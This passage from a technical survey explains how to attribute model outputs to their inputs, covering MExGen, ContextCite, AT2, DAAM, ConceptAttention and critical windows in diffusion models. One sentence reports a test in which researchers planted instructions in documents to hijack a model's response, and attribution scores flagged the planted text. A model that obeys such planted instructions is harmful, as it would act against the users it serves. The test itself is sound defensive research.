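L-SHAP, a local version of Shapley values, can detect some repetition. For each unit, it removes small groups of neighboring units and measures how much further S falls when it removes that unit too. It averages the results within each group size, then across sizes. For DistilBART, MExGen used groups of up to two units, chosen from the two nearest units on each side. A unit in the middle of a text has four such neighbors, which form eleven groups: the empty group, four single units and six pairs.

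If C is one of A's four neighbors, C belongs to one of the four single-unit groups and three of the six pairs. The average further drop is therefore 0 for the empty group, 0.173 for single units and 0.347 for pairs. A's score is the mean of these three averages, 0.173. If C is ten sentences away, A's score is zero again.

Like LIME, C-LIME fits a linear formula to the results, but it uses about five or ten variants per unit, where LIME by default uses thousands in total. It also removes at most two or three units at once, so the variants stay close to the original input, but in a long document very few of them omit both A and C.

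For all three algorithms, the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of units, so MExGen also limits the number of units. It scores sentences first, rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1, and splits only sentences that score above a threshold and are among the k highest. For DistilBART, k was 3 and the threshold was ⅓. For larger models, MExGen split the top quarter of the sentences.

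For an article of 40 sentences with 25 words each, leave-one-out on every word takes 1,000 runs. Scoring the sentences first takes 40 runs. Splitting three of them into words leaves 37 sentences and 75 words, which take another 112 runs, for a total of 152. With ten variants per unit, C-LIME would need 1,520 runs instead of 10,000. The saving depends on the first round being right, because a sentence that scores low there is not split into words. If A and C both score zero, the analyst never sees which of their words mattered.

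### PartitionSHAP, Captum and ContextCite

PartitionSHAP, from the SHAP software library, divides a long input into spans of tokens and gives every token in a span the same score. It produces separate scores for each output token. Monteiro Paes and colleagues added these scores across the output tokens to compare PartitionSHAP with MExGen, which is equivalent to explaining the sum of the output tokens' log probabilities. Captum uses the same sum and offers several attribution algorithms, including leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values.

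| Tool | Number it explains | Input units | Works with text output alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MExGen | Mean log probability, or similarity of a new output to the original | Several levels, from coarse to fine | Yes |
| PartitionSHAP | A score for each output token | Spans of tokens that the program chooses | Yes, with the help of a second model |
| Captum | Summed log probability | Any that the user defines | No |
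| ContextCite | Logit of the statement's probability | One level, usually sentences | No |

Like C-LIME, ContextCite fits a linear formula, but it removes each sentence with probability ½, so a quarter of its variants omit both A and C, wherever they are in the document. An ordinary linear fit to S over these variants would give A and C 0.347 each, half of their joint effect. The drawback is that the model is given documents with about half of their sentences missing.

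The formula predicts the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the statement. The logit is easier to fit with a straight line than p is, because p is limited to the range from 0 to 1 and the logit is not. For a long statement, p is tiny and the logit is almost equal to ln p, the sum that Captum uses.

ContextCite needs fewer runs because it uses LASSO, a fitting method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, it scored 98 sentences using 32 runs instead of the 98 that leave-one-out would have needed. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and removing both had nearly the same effect as adding up the effects of removing each one separately. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. LASSO may work less well for a statement that draws on a whole document, such as a remark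 about its tone.

All of these tools look for the text that caused a statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this *contributive* attribution. *Corroborative* attribution looks for text that supports the statement, as a citation does. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, corroborative attribution may find nothing, while contributive attribution should find the misread sentence. A high contributive score is therefore not evidence that a claim is true.

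The scores can still help check a claim. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the highest-scoring sentences for each of its answers and asked whether the answer followed from them. On 1,000 questions from each of two collections, this separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than giving the model the whole context. They also planted instructions in documents to take over the model's response, and ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score in more than 95% of cases.

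### Testing the scores

A *perturbation curve* shows whether the units with the highest scores matter most. The analyst removes units in order of their scores and plots how much the output has changed, as measured by a scalarizer, against the share of the input removed. In the example with A and B, suppose that removing both sentences gives probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4. Removing A first lowers S by 0.693, and then removing B brings the total drop to 0.805. Removing B first lowers S by only 0.112, and then removing A brings the drop to the same total. The curve that starts with A therefore rises sooner and has more area beneath it.

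Monteiro Paes and colleagues ranked units by score per token, so that long units gain no advantage, and removed up to 20% of the tokens. They used two collections of news articles to summarize, XSum and CNN/Daily Mail, and SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. Each result covers 500 or 1,000 examples. The areas are comparable only within a row, because the scalarizer differs between models:

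| Data | Model | PartitionSHAP | Leave-one-out | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | DistilBART | 9.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 13.6 |
| XSum | Flan-UL2 | 13.7 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 17.2 |
| XSum | Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 22.1 | 22.2 | 22.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 26.1 | 26.3 | 26.4 |
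| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 58.8 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 62.7 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | 38.5 | 54.9 | 57.0 | 56.4 |

MExGen did better than PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight rows, although PartitionSHAP had at least as many runs. In the eighth, MExGen was still ahead for the first 5% of tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that PartitionSHAP catches up later because it removes larger groups of tokens. On DistilBART's XSum summaries, C-LIME clearly beat Captum's version of LIME when both used the same units and number of runs, so C-LIME's restrictions on the variants appear to help.

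Leave-one-out came within about 5% of the best MExGen algorithm in all rows but one, so it is a reasonable first choice when runs take a lot of compute. For Flan-UL2 and Llama-3-8B, however, all three MExGen versions used leave-one-out to score the sentences, so their results were bound to be similar.

Perturbation curves test only the order of the units. ContextCite's evaluation also used the *linear datamodeling score*. To compute it, the analyst removes random sets of sentences, predicts the effect of each removal by adding up the sentences' scores, and takes the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities. ContextCite did well on this measure for two models on three collections of documents. With 32 runs, it also matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on gradients, attention and similarity of meaning. However, both tests rely on removing text, so neither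 can show whether the model reacted to the lost information or to the damaged input.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked language models to rank the parts of an article by their importance to the summaries the models had just written. On XSum, Granite-3.3-8B did much worse than C-LIME when the log probability was the measure, with an area of 9.5 against 18.9. The gap was smaller with BARTScore, at 12.4 against 15.4. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 came close to C-LIME on CNN/Daily Mail, with 13.5 against 14.1, so stronger models may well match C-LIME.

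Human judgments only partly agree with the curves. In a survey, 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company compared highlighted versions of XSum articles with DistilBART's summaries. Of the participants, 57% thought the BERTScore version explained the summary better, and 35% chose the log-probability version. Participants also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although the two had performed about equally well in the automated test. The survey found no significant difference between C-LIME and PartitionSHAP, whose areas were 13.6 and 9.4.

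The participants could see the article, the summary and the colors, but not what the model would have written without a given phrase. Their answers therefore measure how plausible the explanations are rather than how faithful. They do not establish Monteiro Paes and colleagues' suggestion that there may sometimes be no loss in having only the text.

### Long documents and written reasoning

Every new output requires a new set of runs, which takes a lot of computation when the documents are long or an assistant answers many questions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) reduces this computation with AT2, a method that uses attention weights. A language model computes these numbers at each step to determine how much it draws on each earlier token. Each of the model's many attention heads has its own set of weights, and the weights for an output already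 exist when the model finishes writing.

Adding up the attention weights from all heads is unreliable. In ContextCite's tests, this method worked almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. The heads also differ greatly in what they attend to. When a related model, Phi-3.5-mini, answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head gave high weight to the distances of the three field goals in the text, while two others focused on seemingly unrelated words.

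AT2 therefore gives each head its own coefficient. It removes random parts of the input in a set of training examples and adjusts the coefficients until the weighted attention predicts the effects. The score of a sentence in a new document is then

score = sum over all heads of (coefficient of the head) × (attention from that head to the sentence).

Removing parts of the input to measure their effect takes a lot of computation, but AT2 does this only during training, once for each model. In tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, AT2 was about as accurate as methods that repeat the removals for every output, and several times more efficient. However, it requires access to the model's internals, and its scores are predictions of the effect of removal, which could be wrong for texts unlike the training examples.

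Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten the context. On HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require information from several documents, models produced better answers when given only the highest-scoring parts.

The same method applies to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The units are then the sentences of the reasoning, and the output to explain is the final response or a part of it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call this *thought attribution*. It can identify the sentences of the reasoning that a conclusion depends on, but a second attribution is needed to trace those sentences to the user's prompt.

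## Tracing parts of a generated image to words in the prompt

AT2 learns from removal experiments how much each attention head should count. The best-known attribution method for images also uses attention weights, but it sums them over all heads without this training. It produces a heat map for each word of the prompt, drawn over the generated picture.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced this method, called diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM), in *What the DAAM*. They first considered gradient saliency and perturbation, the methods used for classifiers. Gradient saliency would take too much computation, because it needs a backward pass for every pixel at every step. Perturbation was no easier, because in their trials even small changes to the input produced a very different image. They therefore used attention weights, which need no extra runs.

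### How words reach the image

The denoising network works on a grid of positions, each of which corresponds to a patch of the image. In a cross-attention layer, the network computes a query vector from the current state of each position, and a key vector and a value vector from each prompt token. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of that token's value the position receives:

weight of token k = softmax over all tokens of (query · keyₖ / √d),

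where d is the length of the key vectors. Suppose that at one position the scaled matches are 1 for "red", 2 for "apple" and 0 for "table". The weights are then 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, and the position receives the three values mixed in those proportions.

The weights for "apple" at all positions form a map. Every head in every cross-attention layer produces its own map at every step. Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image model, has 128 such heads, so a run of 30 steps produces 3,840 maps for each token.

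### From thousands of maps to one

DAAM records all the maps for a word. Because the layers work at different resolutions, it enlarges each map to a common size by bicubic interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the known points. It then adds the maps up:

Dₖ(x, y) = sum over all steps t, layers i and heads h of Fₜ,ᵢ,ₕ,ₖ(x, y),

where F is the enlarged map for word k. To turn the heat map into an outline, DAAM keeps every point whose value is at least a fraction τ of the map's maximum. If the maximum is 200 and τ is 0.4, it keeps everything from 80 upward.

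Tang and colleagues tested the outlines on 200 images from Stable Diffusion 2.0. Half were generated from ordinary photo captions and half from captions with their nouns swapped at random, which describe unlikely scenes. Two annotators drew masks by hand around the objects named in each prompt. Each outline's score is its intersection over union (IoU) with the hand-drawn mask, which is the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers. An outline and a mask of equal size that share three quarters of their area score 60%.

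| Method | Mean IoU, ordinary captions | Mean IoU, swapped nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the whole image | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| STEGO, trained without masks | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.4 | 60.7 | 58.3 |
| CLIPSeg, trained with masks | 71.6 | 70.9 |

DAAM therefore finds objects fairly well, although nobody trained the image model to outline them. For words with no clear outline, such as "running", Tang and colleagues tested the maps' plausibility, not their faithfulness, by asking people to rate them on a five-point scale. Maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives scored close to "good", and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair".

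The maps can also help diagnose a failed image. The prompt "a giraffe and a zebra" often produces only one of the animals. Across 1,000 prompts that named two objects, both objects appeared in 61% of images when they were of different kinds and 52% when they were of the same kind. When the two words' maps overlapped heavily, at most 36% of the images were correct, compared with over 70% when there was little overlap. Heavy overlap is a useful warning sign, but it may be a result of the failure as well as a cause, because the two words have to share a region if the image contains only one animal.

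### What the sum hides

Adding up the attention from every step discards information about when it occurred. If the attention to "bird" falls on the left half of the picture for 15 steps and on the right half for the next 15, the total is the same as if it had covered the whole picture at half the strength for all 30 steps.

Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, therefore keep a separate map for each step. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 30 steps on 60 prompts, with the same 16 random seeds for every prompt, and measured how spread out each map was by its entropy:

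H = −sum over all positions of p · ln p,

where p is a position's share of the word's attention. Attention spread evenly over 4,096 positions has an entropy of 8.3, and attention spread evenly over 100 positions has one of 4.6. They also measured how much each map differed from the one before it.

In Xiao and Legrady's main example, a bird on a branch, attention was broad and moved a lot in the early steps, changed less in the middle steps, and was only slightly refined in the late ones. For a red apple on a wooden table, the late maps showed "apple" concentrated on the fruit and "table" spread across the surface below. The software divides every run into four phases, a number Xiao and Legrady chose for the display. Most of the eight people in their pilot study found four phases, but because of that choice, their answers are not evidence that generation has four.

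Tang and colleagues found that leaving out early or late steps made the outlines less accurate. Summing over all the steps is therefore a good way to locate an object, though it is poorly suited to learning when the object took its place.

Adding up the attention maps from all the heads also loses information. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) kept only the heads most relevant to a concept. They generated random images and ranked the heads by how often each gave more attention to words for that concept than to words for 33 others. They then averaged the maps of the top 30 of the 128 heads in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

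On 100 pictures of animals, the 30 selected heads had a mean IoU of 77.7% at τ = 0.4, measured against masks drawn by another program. DAAM, which uses all heads, had 75.4%, and the 30 least relevant heads had 61.7%. The gain over DAAM is small and may not hold for other pictures, because Park and colleagues chose the number 30 on the same pictures. With 20 or 40 heads, the score at this threshold was lower than DAAM's.

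Selecting heads is more useful for ambiguous words. The prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk" produced both an animal and a computer mouse. DAAM's map for "mouse" marked both, while the heads for animals marked only the animal and the heads for electronics marked only the device. This shows that the model used both meanings of the word.

### Transformer-based image models and video

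Newer image models, such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3, process prompt tokens and image patches together and update both in every layer. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to make heat maps for these models. The user names some concepts, such as "cat" and "sky", and the program adds a token for each. The concept tokens receive information from the image patches and from one another but send none to the patches, so the image doesn't change.

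The map compares the output vectors of the attention layer, which contain the information that each token or patch has collected, instead of using the attention weights. At each patch it is

softmax over concepts of (output of the patch · output of the concept),

averaged over several layers. Helbling and colleagues tested it on photographs with known object masks, to which they added noise before running them through Flux. A medium amount of noise worked best. The table gives the mean IoU:

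| Map | One main object, ImageNet photos | One class of object, PascalVOC photos | Several classes, PascalVOC photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM on Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Attention weights in Flux | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| ConceptAttention in Flux | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |

The comparison within Flux is more informative because DAAM ran on a different model. Helbling and colleagues also applied ConceptAttention to video generators, where each word has a map for every frame. *TempoControl* (2025), a method for controlling when an object appears, uses such maps but leaves out the first frame, where the attention values do not reliably follow the words.

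ConceptAttention also shows why accurate outlines are weak evidence about causes. A concept token is designed to have no effect on the image, and the user can choose a word that was never in the prompt, yet the token's map can still outline the object almost perfectly. A map for "cat" shows where the network represents a cat, but not how the word "cat" in the prompt affected the image.

### Attention and cause

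The main objection to attention heat maps is that attention shows where information could flow, not what caused the pixels. One reason is that a token's contribution is its attention weight multiplied by its value, and the map shows only the weight. If a position gives weight 0.9 to a token whose value is 0.1, and weight 0.1 to a token whose value is 5, the first contributes 0.09 and the second 0.5, but a map of the weights would rank the first higher.

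Another reason is that the text encoder mixes information from different words before the image model receives it. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (2024) explains that in CLIP, the encoder of the early Stable Diffusion models, each token's vector contains information from the tokens before it. The padding tokens after the last word contain information from the whole prompt, and *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing* (2024) concludes that image models depend on these tokens. Part of a word's influence can therefore pass through tokens that its heat map leaves out.

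Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* with the prompt "a puppy wearing a hat". The maps for "puppy" and "hat" were dim and blurry, while the map for the start token, which precedes every prompt, was bright. In CLIP, nothing comes before the start token, so its vector is the same for every prompt and cannot explain why this picture contains a puppy.

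A word can also change a region that its own heat map does not mark. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, encoded whole prompts for Flux and other models, replaced all but a few of the resulting vectors with padding, and generated images from what was left. From the prompt "a pool by a table", the vector for "pool" alone produced a pool table. With "chair" in place of "table", it produced a swimming pool. The word "table" determined what kind of pool appeared, but the image model received this information through the token "pool", so a heat map would show the effect of "table" under "pool".

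Kaplan and colleagues found that one item in a prompt carried visible information about another in only about 11% of 15,950 pairs. Within an item, one or two tokens often carry the meaning. Of the three tokens in "pelican", only "lic" produced a pelican, so the choice of token can matter when an analyst draws a map for a long word.

In *AttentionBender*, Cole and Grierson (2026) tested the role of attention by altering the attention maps of a small video model, Wan 2.1, during generation. They made 4,560 videos and compared them by eye. Shifting the maps of all words to one side moved the subject in that direction, though often with heavy distortion, so attention does influence the layout. Changes in the first three of ten steps had more effect than changes in the last three. But turning the maps upside down did not produce an upside-down horse, and heavily altering the map of the main noun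 alone often left the video almost unchanged. The noun may still have mattered, since its meaning can reach the image through other tokens, but its map was a poor guide to what altering that map would do.

A heat map is enough to find the region that a noun names, for example when selecting an object for editing or noticing that two nouns correspond to the same animal. It is unreliable for predicting the effect of a different prompt, especially with adjectives and settings. Tang and colleagues changed "rusty" to "metallic" or "wooden" in a prompt about a shovel in a clean shed, while keeping the attention maps fixed to preserve the layout. The shed turned grey or wooden along with the shovel. The map for "rusty" had spread well beyond the shovel, but only the new images showed the adjective's effect there.

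### Changing the words

To measure a word's effect, an analyst has to change the word. Styborski and colleagues do this without generating a new picture. They take a noisy image at one step, replace one token with random others, and measure how much the predicted noise changes at each position:

sensitivity = average over replacements of (noise estimate with the original prompt − noise estimate with the changed prompt)².

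The resulting maps for "puppy" and "hat" matched the objects better than the attention maps did. They also include influence that passes through other tokens, because the replacement happens before the text encoder. However, they measure only the word's direct effect at one step and miss its effect on the noisy image at earlier steps.

SMILE, which Dehghani applied to image editing, leaves out various sets of words from an instruction such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing" and generates a complete edit of the same photograph from each shortened version. It compares each result with the edit made from the full instruction, using DINOv2, a network that represents the content of images as vectors. SMILE then fits a linear formula, as LIME does. The resulting scores show which words changed the picture, here mainly "snowing", but not which parts of the picture they changed.

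To separate real changes from noise, SMILE pools the numbers from two results, draws random sets from the pool 100,000 times, and counts how often they differ by at least as much as the two results did. It then discards variants whose changes it can't distinguish from noise, which removes useful evidence from the fit. If leaving out "the" changes nothing, for example, the discarded variant was the best evidence that "the" has no effect.

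Regeneration can also explain features that the prompt doesn't specify, for which no word has a heat map. Lin, Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2023), in *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models*, asked which words made Stable Diffusion 1.4 show mostly men for "a respected doctor at the hospital". They replaced one word at a time with words that a language model suggested, generated new images, and used an image classifier as the scalarizer. The classifier labeled 16% of the original images as female. The share rose to 53% when they replaced "doctor" and to 27% when they replaced "respected". It fell to 0% when they replaced "hospital", so the word for the place may have affected the gender of the person shown.

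These figures may be unreliable. The percentages suggest about 15 images per replaced word, and a sample that small would contain no women about 7% of the time even if the true rate were 16%. One of the replacements for "respected" was "female", which would by itself raise the share of women. The figures also depend on the classifier, which labeled about 33 of the 140 people in these images as women, while a second classifier labeled 13.

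Replacing single words can also miss an effect that several words share, just as leave-one-out misses a fact that two sentences repeat. When Lin and colleagues replaced any single word in "the ceo of a fortune 500 company", the model still produced only men, so every word scored zero. When they also replaced words in pairs, "ceo" and "company" had the largest scores.

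## Finding the step at which a feature was decided

Replacing the word "hospital" can show that the word affected who appears in a picture, but not when during generation the person's gender became fixed. To find that step, an analyst can stop a run partway through and see which results are still possible.

### Resampling curves

*The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow et al., 2023) introduced this method for diffusion models as part of a study of training data. The analyst saves the noisy image at step t, finishes generation from it many times with new random draws, and records the share of the resulting images that have the feature. Repeating this at other steps gives a curve that starts near the model's overall rate for the feature and, if the finished image has the feature, ends at 1. Georgiev and colleagues consider the steps where the curve rises most steeply to be the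 most responsible for the feature.

Georgiev and colleagues' main example is a picture of a horse from a model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The scalarizer was a classifier that labeled each rollout. Steps count down from 1,000 to 0, and the share of rollouts labeled as horses rose rapidly between about steps 650 and 500, which is 35% to 50% of the way through the run. Before this interval, the same noisy image could easily have become something else. A short interval in which a feature is decided is called a *critical window*. They also found critical windows in Stable Diffusion 2, a much larger model.

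Small bumps in a curve mean little, because with 100 rollouts per step, a share near one half has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Some features also have no window. If the prompt asks for a horse and the model nearly always draws one, the share is close to 1 from the start, and the prompt explains the horse better than any step does.

A rising curve reflects the analyst's choice of an image that ended up as a horse, not steady progress toward one. *Commitment Before Realization* (Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys, 2026) proves for diffusion language models that the share of rollouts with a given feature stays the same on average from one step to the next. *Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem* (Bozorgnia, 2026) proves this for models that use continuous noise. If 40% of the rollouts from one state are horses, the next random draw might lead with equal probability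 to a state with 70% or one with 10%. A steep rise therefore marks the steps where chance had a large effect on the feature.

Once the share of rollouts that belong to one class is close to 1, it rarely falls back. Bozorgnia shows that if 95% of the rollouts from a state belong to one class, that class remains the most probable one for the rest of the run in at least 90% of cases. The result assumes that the network's noise estimates are exact.

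### Adding noise to a finished output

The *forward-reverse experiment* requires only the finished output, whereas a resampling curve requires the saved states of the original run. The analyst adds noise to the output up to some level, generates again from there, and checks whether the feature survives. With a language model, the analyst deletes the last tokens instead of adding noise. This is the same as resampling, because cutting a text at a given token always leaves the same beginning. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) points out that the two methods differ for images, because each repetition starts from a new noisy version. The result therefore describes the image rather than one particular run.

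Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, proved a theorem about this experiment that covers both kinds of model. It uses the total variation distance D between two groups of outputs, which is 0 if the groups are identical and 1 if they have no outputs in common. Let A be a small group, such as brown cats, B a larger group that includes it, such as all cats, and ε a small tolerance. Two noise levels matter:

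T_end = the lowest noise level at which D(noisy A, noisy B) ≤ ε

T_start = the highest noise level at which D(noisy B, noisy everything else) ≥ 1 − ε².

If the analyst adds noise to images from A up to any level between T_end and T_start and generates again, the new images satisfy

D(new images, B) ≤ ε × (1 + max(1, W)/√2),

where W is the probability of an image outside B divided by that of an image inside it. In other words, brown cats come back as cats of all colors, in roughly their usual proportions.

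The proof has two parts. First, at these noise levels, noisy images of brown cats are nearly indistinguishable from noisy images of cats in general, so generating from either must give nearly the same results. Second, noisy images of cats hardly overlap with noisy images of other things, so generating from a noisy cat nearly always gives a cat. With less noise, generating from a noisy brown cat reliably gives a brown cat. The critical window for the color lies between the highest noise level at which this happens and T_end.

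If ε = 0.1 and half of all images show cats, the bound is 0.17. If only a tenth show cats, it is 0.74, which guarantees little. The theorem also guarantees nothing when T_end is higher than T_start, which could happen if brown cats resembled brown dogs more than they resembled white cats. But it assumes almost nothing about the data, whereas Li and Chen's earlier version applied only to diffusion models and to data made up of groups with a single peak each, and its bounds grew weaker as the number of dimensions increased.

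### A case with two groups

Suppose a model's images form two equally common groups, each a standard bell-shaped cloud, with centers in opposite directions from the origin, each at distance 10. Let the noise grow with time t, with aₜ = e^(−2t) in the earlier formula for a noisy image, so that the original image is multiplied by e^(−t). Generation runs from large t down to 0.

If the network's estimates are exact, the share of rollouts that end in a group equals the group's posterior probability, the probability that the noisy state came from that group. Both noisy clouds keep a spread of 1, and their centers lie at distance 10e^(−t) from the origin. At the center of one cloud, Bayes' rule gives that group a probability of

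1 / (1 + exp(−200 · e^(−2t))).

| Time t | Remaining strength of the image, e^(−t) | Share of rollouts that end in this group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.62 |
| ln 10 ≈ 2.3 | 0.100 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.975 |

Most of the change happens between t = 3 and t = 2, but individual runs vary. At t = ln 10, about 16% of the noisy states that come from one group lie closer to the other, so a run can still switch groups.

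For this case, Li and colleagues place the window between ln 10 − ln ln(1/(2ε²)) and ln 10 + ln 2 + ln(1/ε). With ε = 0.1, the window runs from 0.9 to 5.3. This is wider than the rise in the table because the theorem guarantees a small error at both ends. If the centers were at distance 1,000 instead of 10, the window would move up by ln 100, or 4.6, and keep the same width.

The distance between two possible results therefore determines when the model settles on one of them. Bozorgnia gives a formula for a model that can produce only two images, each at distance m from their midpoint. The distribution of noisy images changes from one peak to two at t = ½ ln(1 + m²), and the share sharpens around that time. If the images differ by 1 unit of brightness in every pixel of a 100-by-100 patch, m is 50 and the time is 3.9. If they differ by 1 unit in a single pixel, m is 0.5 and the time is 0.11,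 almost at the end of generation. Li and Chen proved a more general result for nested groups, where a run passes through a series of windows, such as one that decides the animal and a later one that decides its color.

How sharp a window looks also depends on the horizontal axis. According to *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026), the window has a roughly fixed width in time if the process shrinks the image while adding noise, as here. If the process only adds noise, the width grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. To compare two models, it is therefore better to plot the share against the signal-to-noise ratio than against the step number.

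Theorists also date the decision by other methods, whose results may differ from the resampling curve. Some use the time when a new peak appears in the distribution of noisy images, and others use the time when the sampler starts to push states away from the midpoint. Causin and Marta (2026), in *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models*, show that the time when the push starts depends on the sampler and the noise schedule, while the signal-to-noise ratio at which the peak appears does not. They also found that for pairs of clothing classes, a new peak appears beside the existing one, whereas in the symmetric case above, one peak splits in two. The resampling share is more useful for explaining an output because it counts actual results.

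### Critical windows in written answers

Li and colleagues first tested their theory on a text whose decisions were easy to locate. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to fill in five blanks, choosing between two words for each, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja", and then resampled from different points in its answer. The probability of getting the same answers again jumped exactly where each chosen word began.

They then cut short three models' answers to questions from seven mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, using 400 questions from each. At every cut they let the model continue 100 times and recorded how often it reached its original final answer. They counted a critical window wherever this share rose by more than 0.5 between one cut and the next. The results for MATH, a collection of competition problems, were:

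| Model | Answers with a critical window | Accuracy without a window minus accuracy with one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.2% | 41 points |
| Phi-3-7B | 30.2% | 36 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16.6% | 46 points |

Across all the benchmarks, the gap in accuracy ranged from 3 to 73 points. Some sudden turns in the reasoning surely cause mistakes, but part of the gap follows from the definition of a window. A share can rise by more than 0.5 only if it was below 0.5 before, so the model would have reached an answer with a window in fewer than half of its continuations from the point just before the rise. Such answers are likely to be wrong more often than answers the model gives nearly every time. A fairer comparison would match answers by how often the model gives them from the start.

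### When the sampler adds no noise

With a deterministic sampler, the resampling curve can't show when a feature was decided. Finishing the run 100 times from any saved state gives the same picture 100 times, so the share of horses is 1 at every step, including the first. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (Beyler and Bach, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model of two groups. Under a stochastic sampler, a path can still end in either group until a window partway through the run, while under a deterministic one, the starting point already determines the group. Greedy decoding has the same effect in a language model, because the prompt alone determines the text.

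Continuing from a deterministic sampler's saved states with a stochastic sampler describes a different process and can mislead, as Bozorgnia's formulas show. Suppose a model can produce only two pictures, a dog with probability 75% and a cat with probability 25%. The deterministic sampler gives the cat whenever the starting noise, measured along the line from the cat to the dog, is below −0.67, which happens in 25% of runs. A stochastic sampler that starts from the same noise gives the dog 75% of the time. In a run that produced the cat, the analyst would see the cat's share of the continuations begin at 25% and rise during a window of steps, although the starting noise had already determined the result.

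The question "When was it decided?" therefore has to be made more specific. An analyst can ask how much new noise would be needed to change the feature. The forward-reverse experiment measures this for any sampler, as Li and Chen note, but the result describes the finished image and the model, not an event in the run. An analyst can also ask how close the starting noise was to a value that would have given a different result, or when the feature first became visible in the network's estimate of the finished image.

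### Predicted final images

The noisy images in a diffusion run show little until late, but a prediction of the final image is available at every step. Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, used these predictions to study a picture that contained only a dog, although the prompt was "Image of dog and cat sitting on sofa". At an intermediate step, the predicted image had included a cat's face.

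Gandikota and Bau also compared Stable Diffusion XL with distilled versions that other researchers had trained to finish in a few steps. In the original model, the predicted image took about 30% of the steps to reach the structure of the final picture, while in the distilled models it took only one step. Distilled models also tend to produce similar pictures from different starting noise. To test whether the first step was responsible, they ran that step with the original model and the rest with a distilled one. This restored the variety, which in some respects exceeded the original model's. Because this test changed a step, it gives stronger evidence than looking at the predicted images alone.

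Early predicted images are blurred because they approximate the mean of all the images that could still result. The network is trained to minimize squared error, and this mean is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. If a pixel would be white (1) in 60% of those images and black (0) in 40%, the prediction is 0.6, a gray that may appear in none of them. In the two-group case, for a state at the center of one group's noisy cloud, the predicted image lies 3% of the way from the midpoint between the groups to that group's center at t = 4, 76% at t = ln 10 and 95% at t = 2.

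Gandikota and Bau say the model first included the cat's face and later dropped it. But a faint face would also appear if only some of the possible final images contained a cat. Resampling with a stochastic sampler from the step where the face appears would show how many do.

### Candidate solutions in generated videos

The same problem affects a more ambitious use of predicted images. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied video models that solve visual puzzles, such as moving a robot through a maze. The main model was a version of Wan 2.2 with extra training on such tasks. Wang and colleagues argue that these models reason over the denoising steps, each of which updates all frames at once, and not from frame to frame, as earlier work had suggested.

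In the predicted videos from early steps, the robot took both the upper and the lower route through the maze. The upper route then faded, leaving only the lower one. In another video, a plant appeared to move toward four different shelves before ending up at one of them. Wang and colleagues inspected 200 examples by hand and found several candidate solutions, side by side or overlapping, in 72% of them. The rest were mostly simpler tasks, where the model went straight to a solution. In some runs, an early prediction was wrong and a later one corrected it.

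Wang and colleagues interpret this as a search in which the model explores several solutions and eliminates the bad ones. But an average of the possible endings would look the same. If half of those endings use each route, the predicted video shows two faint robots. Wang and colleagues reply that ordinary blur has no clear meaning, whereas these candidates are coherent and fit the task, and that such candidates are more common in the model with extra training than in general video models. Neither point rules out averaging, because an average of coherent solutions also contains coherent solutions, and a model that has learned to solve puzzles should have more of them among its possible endings. If the sampler is deterministic, as is standard for this type of model, the route is already fixed while both robots are still visible.

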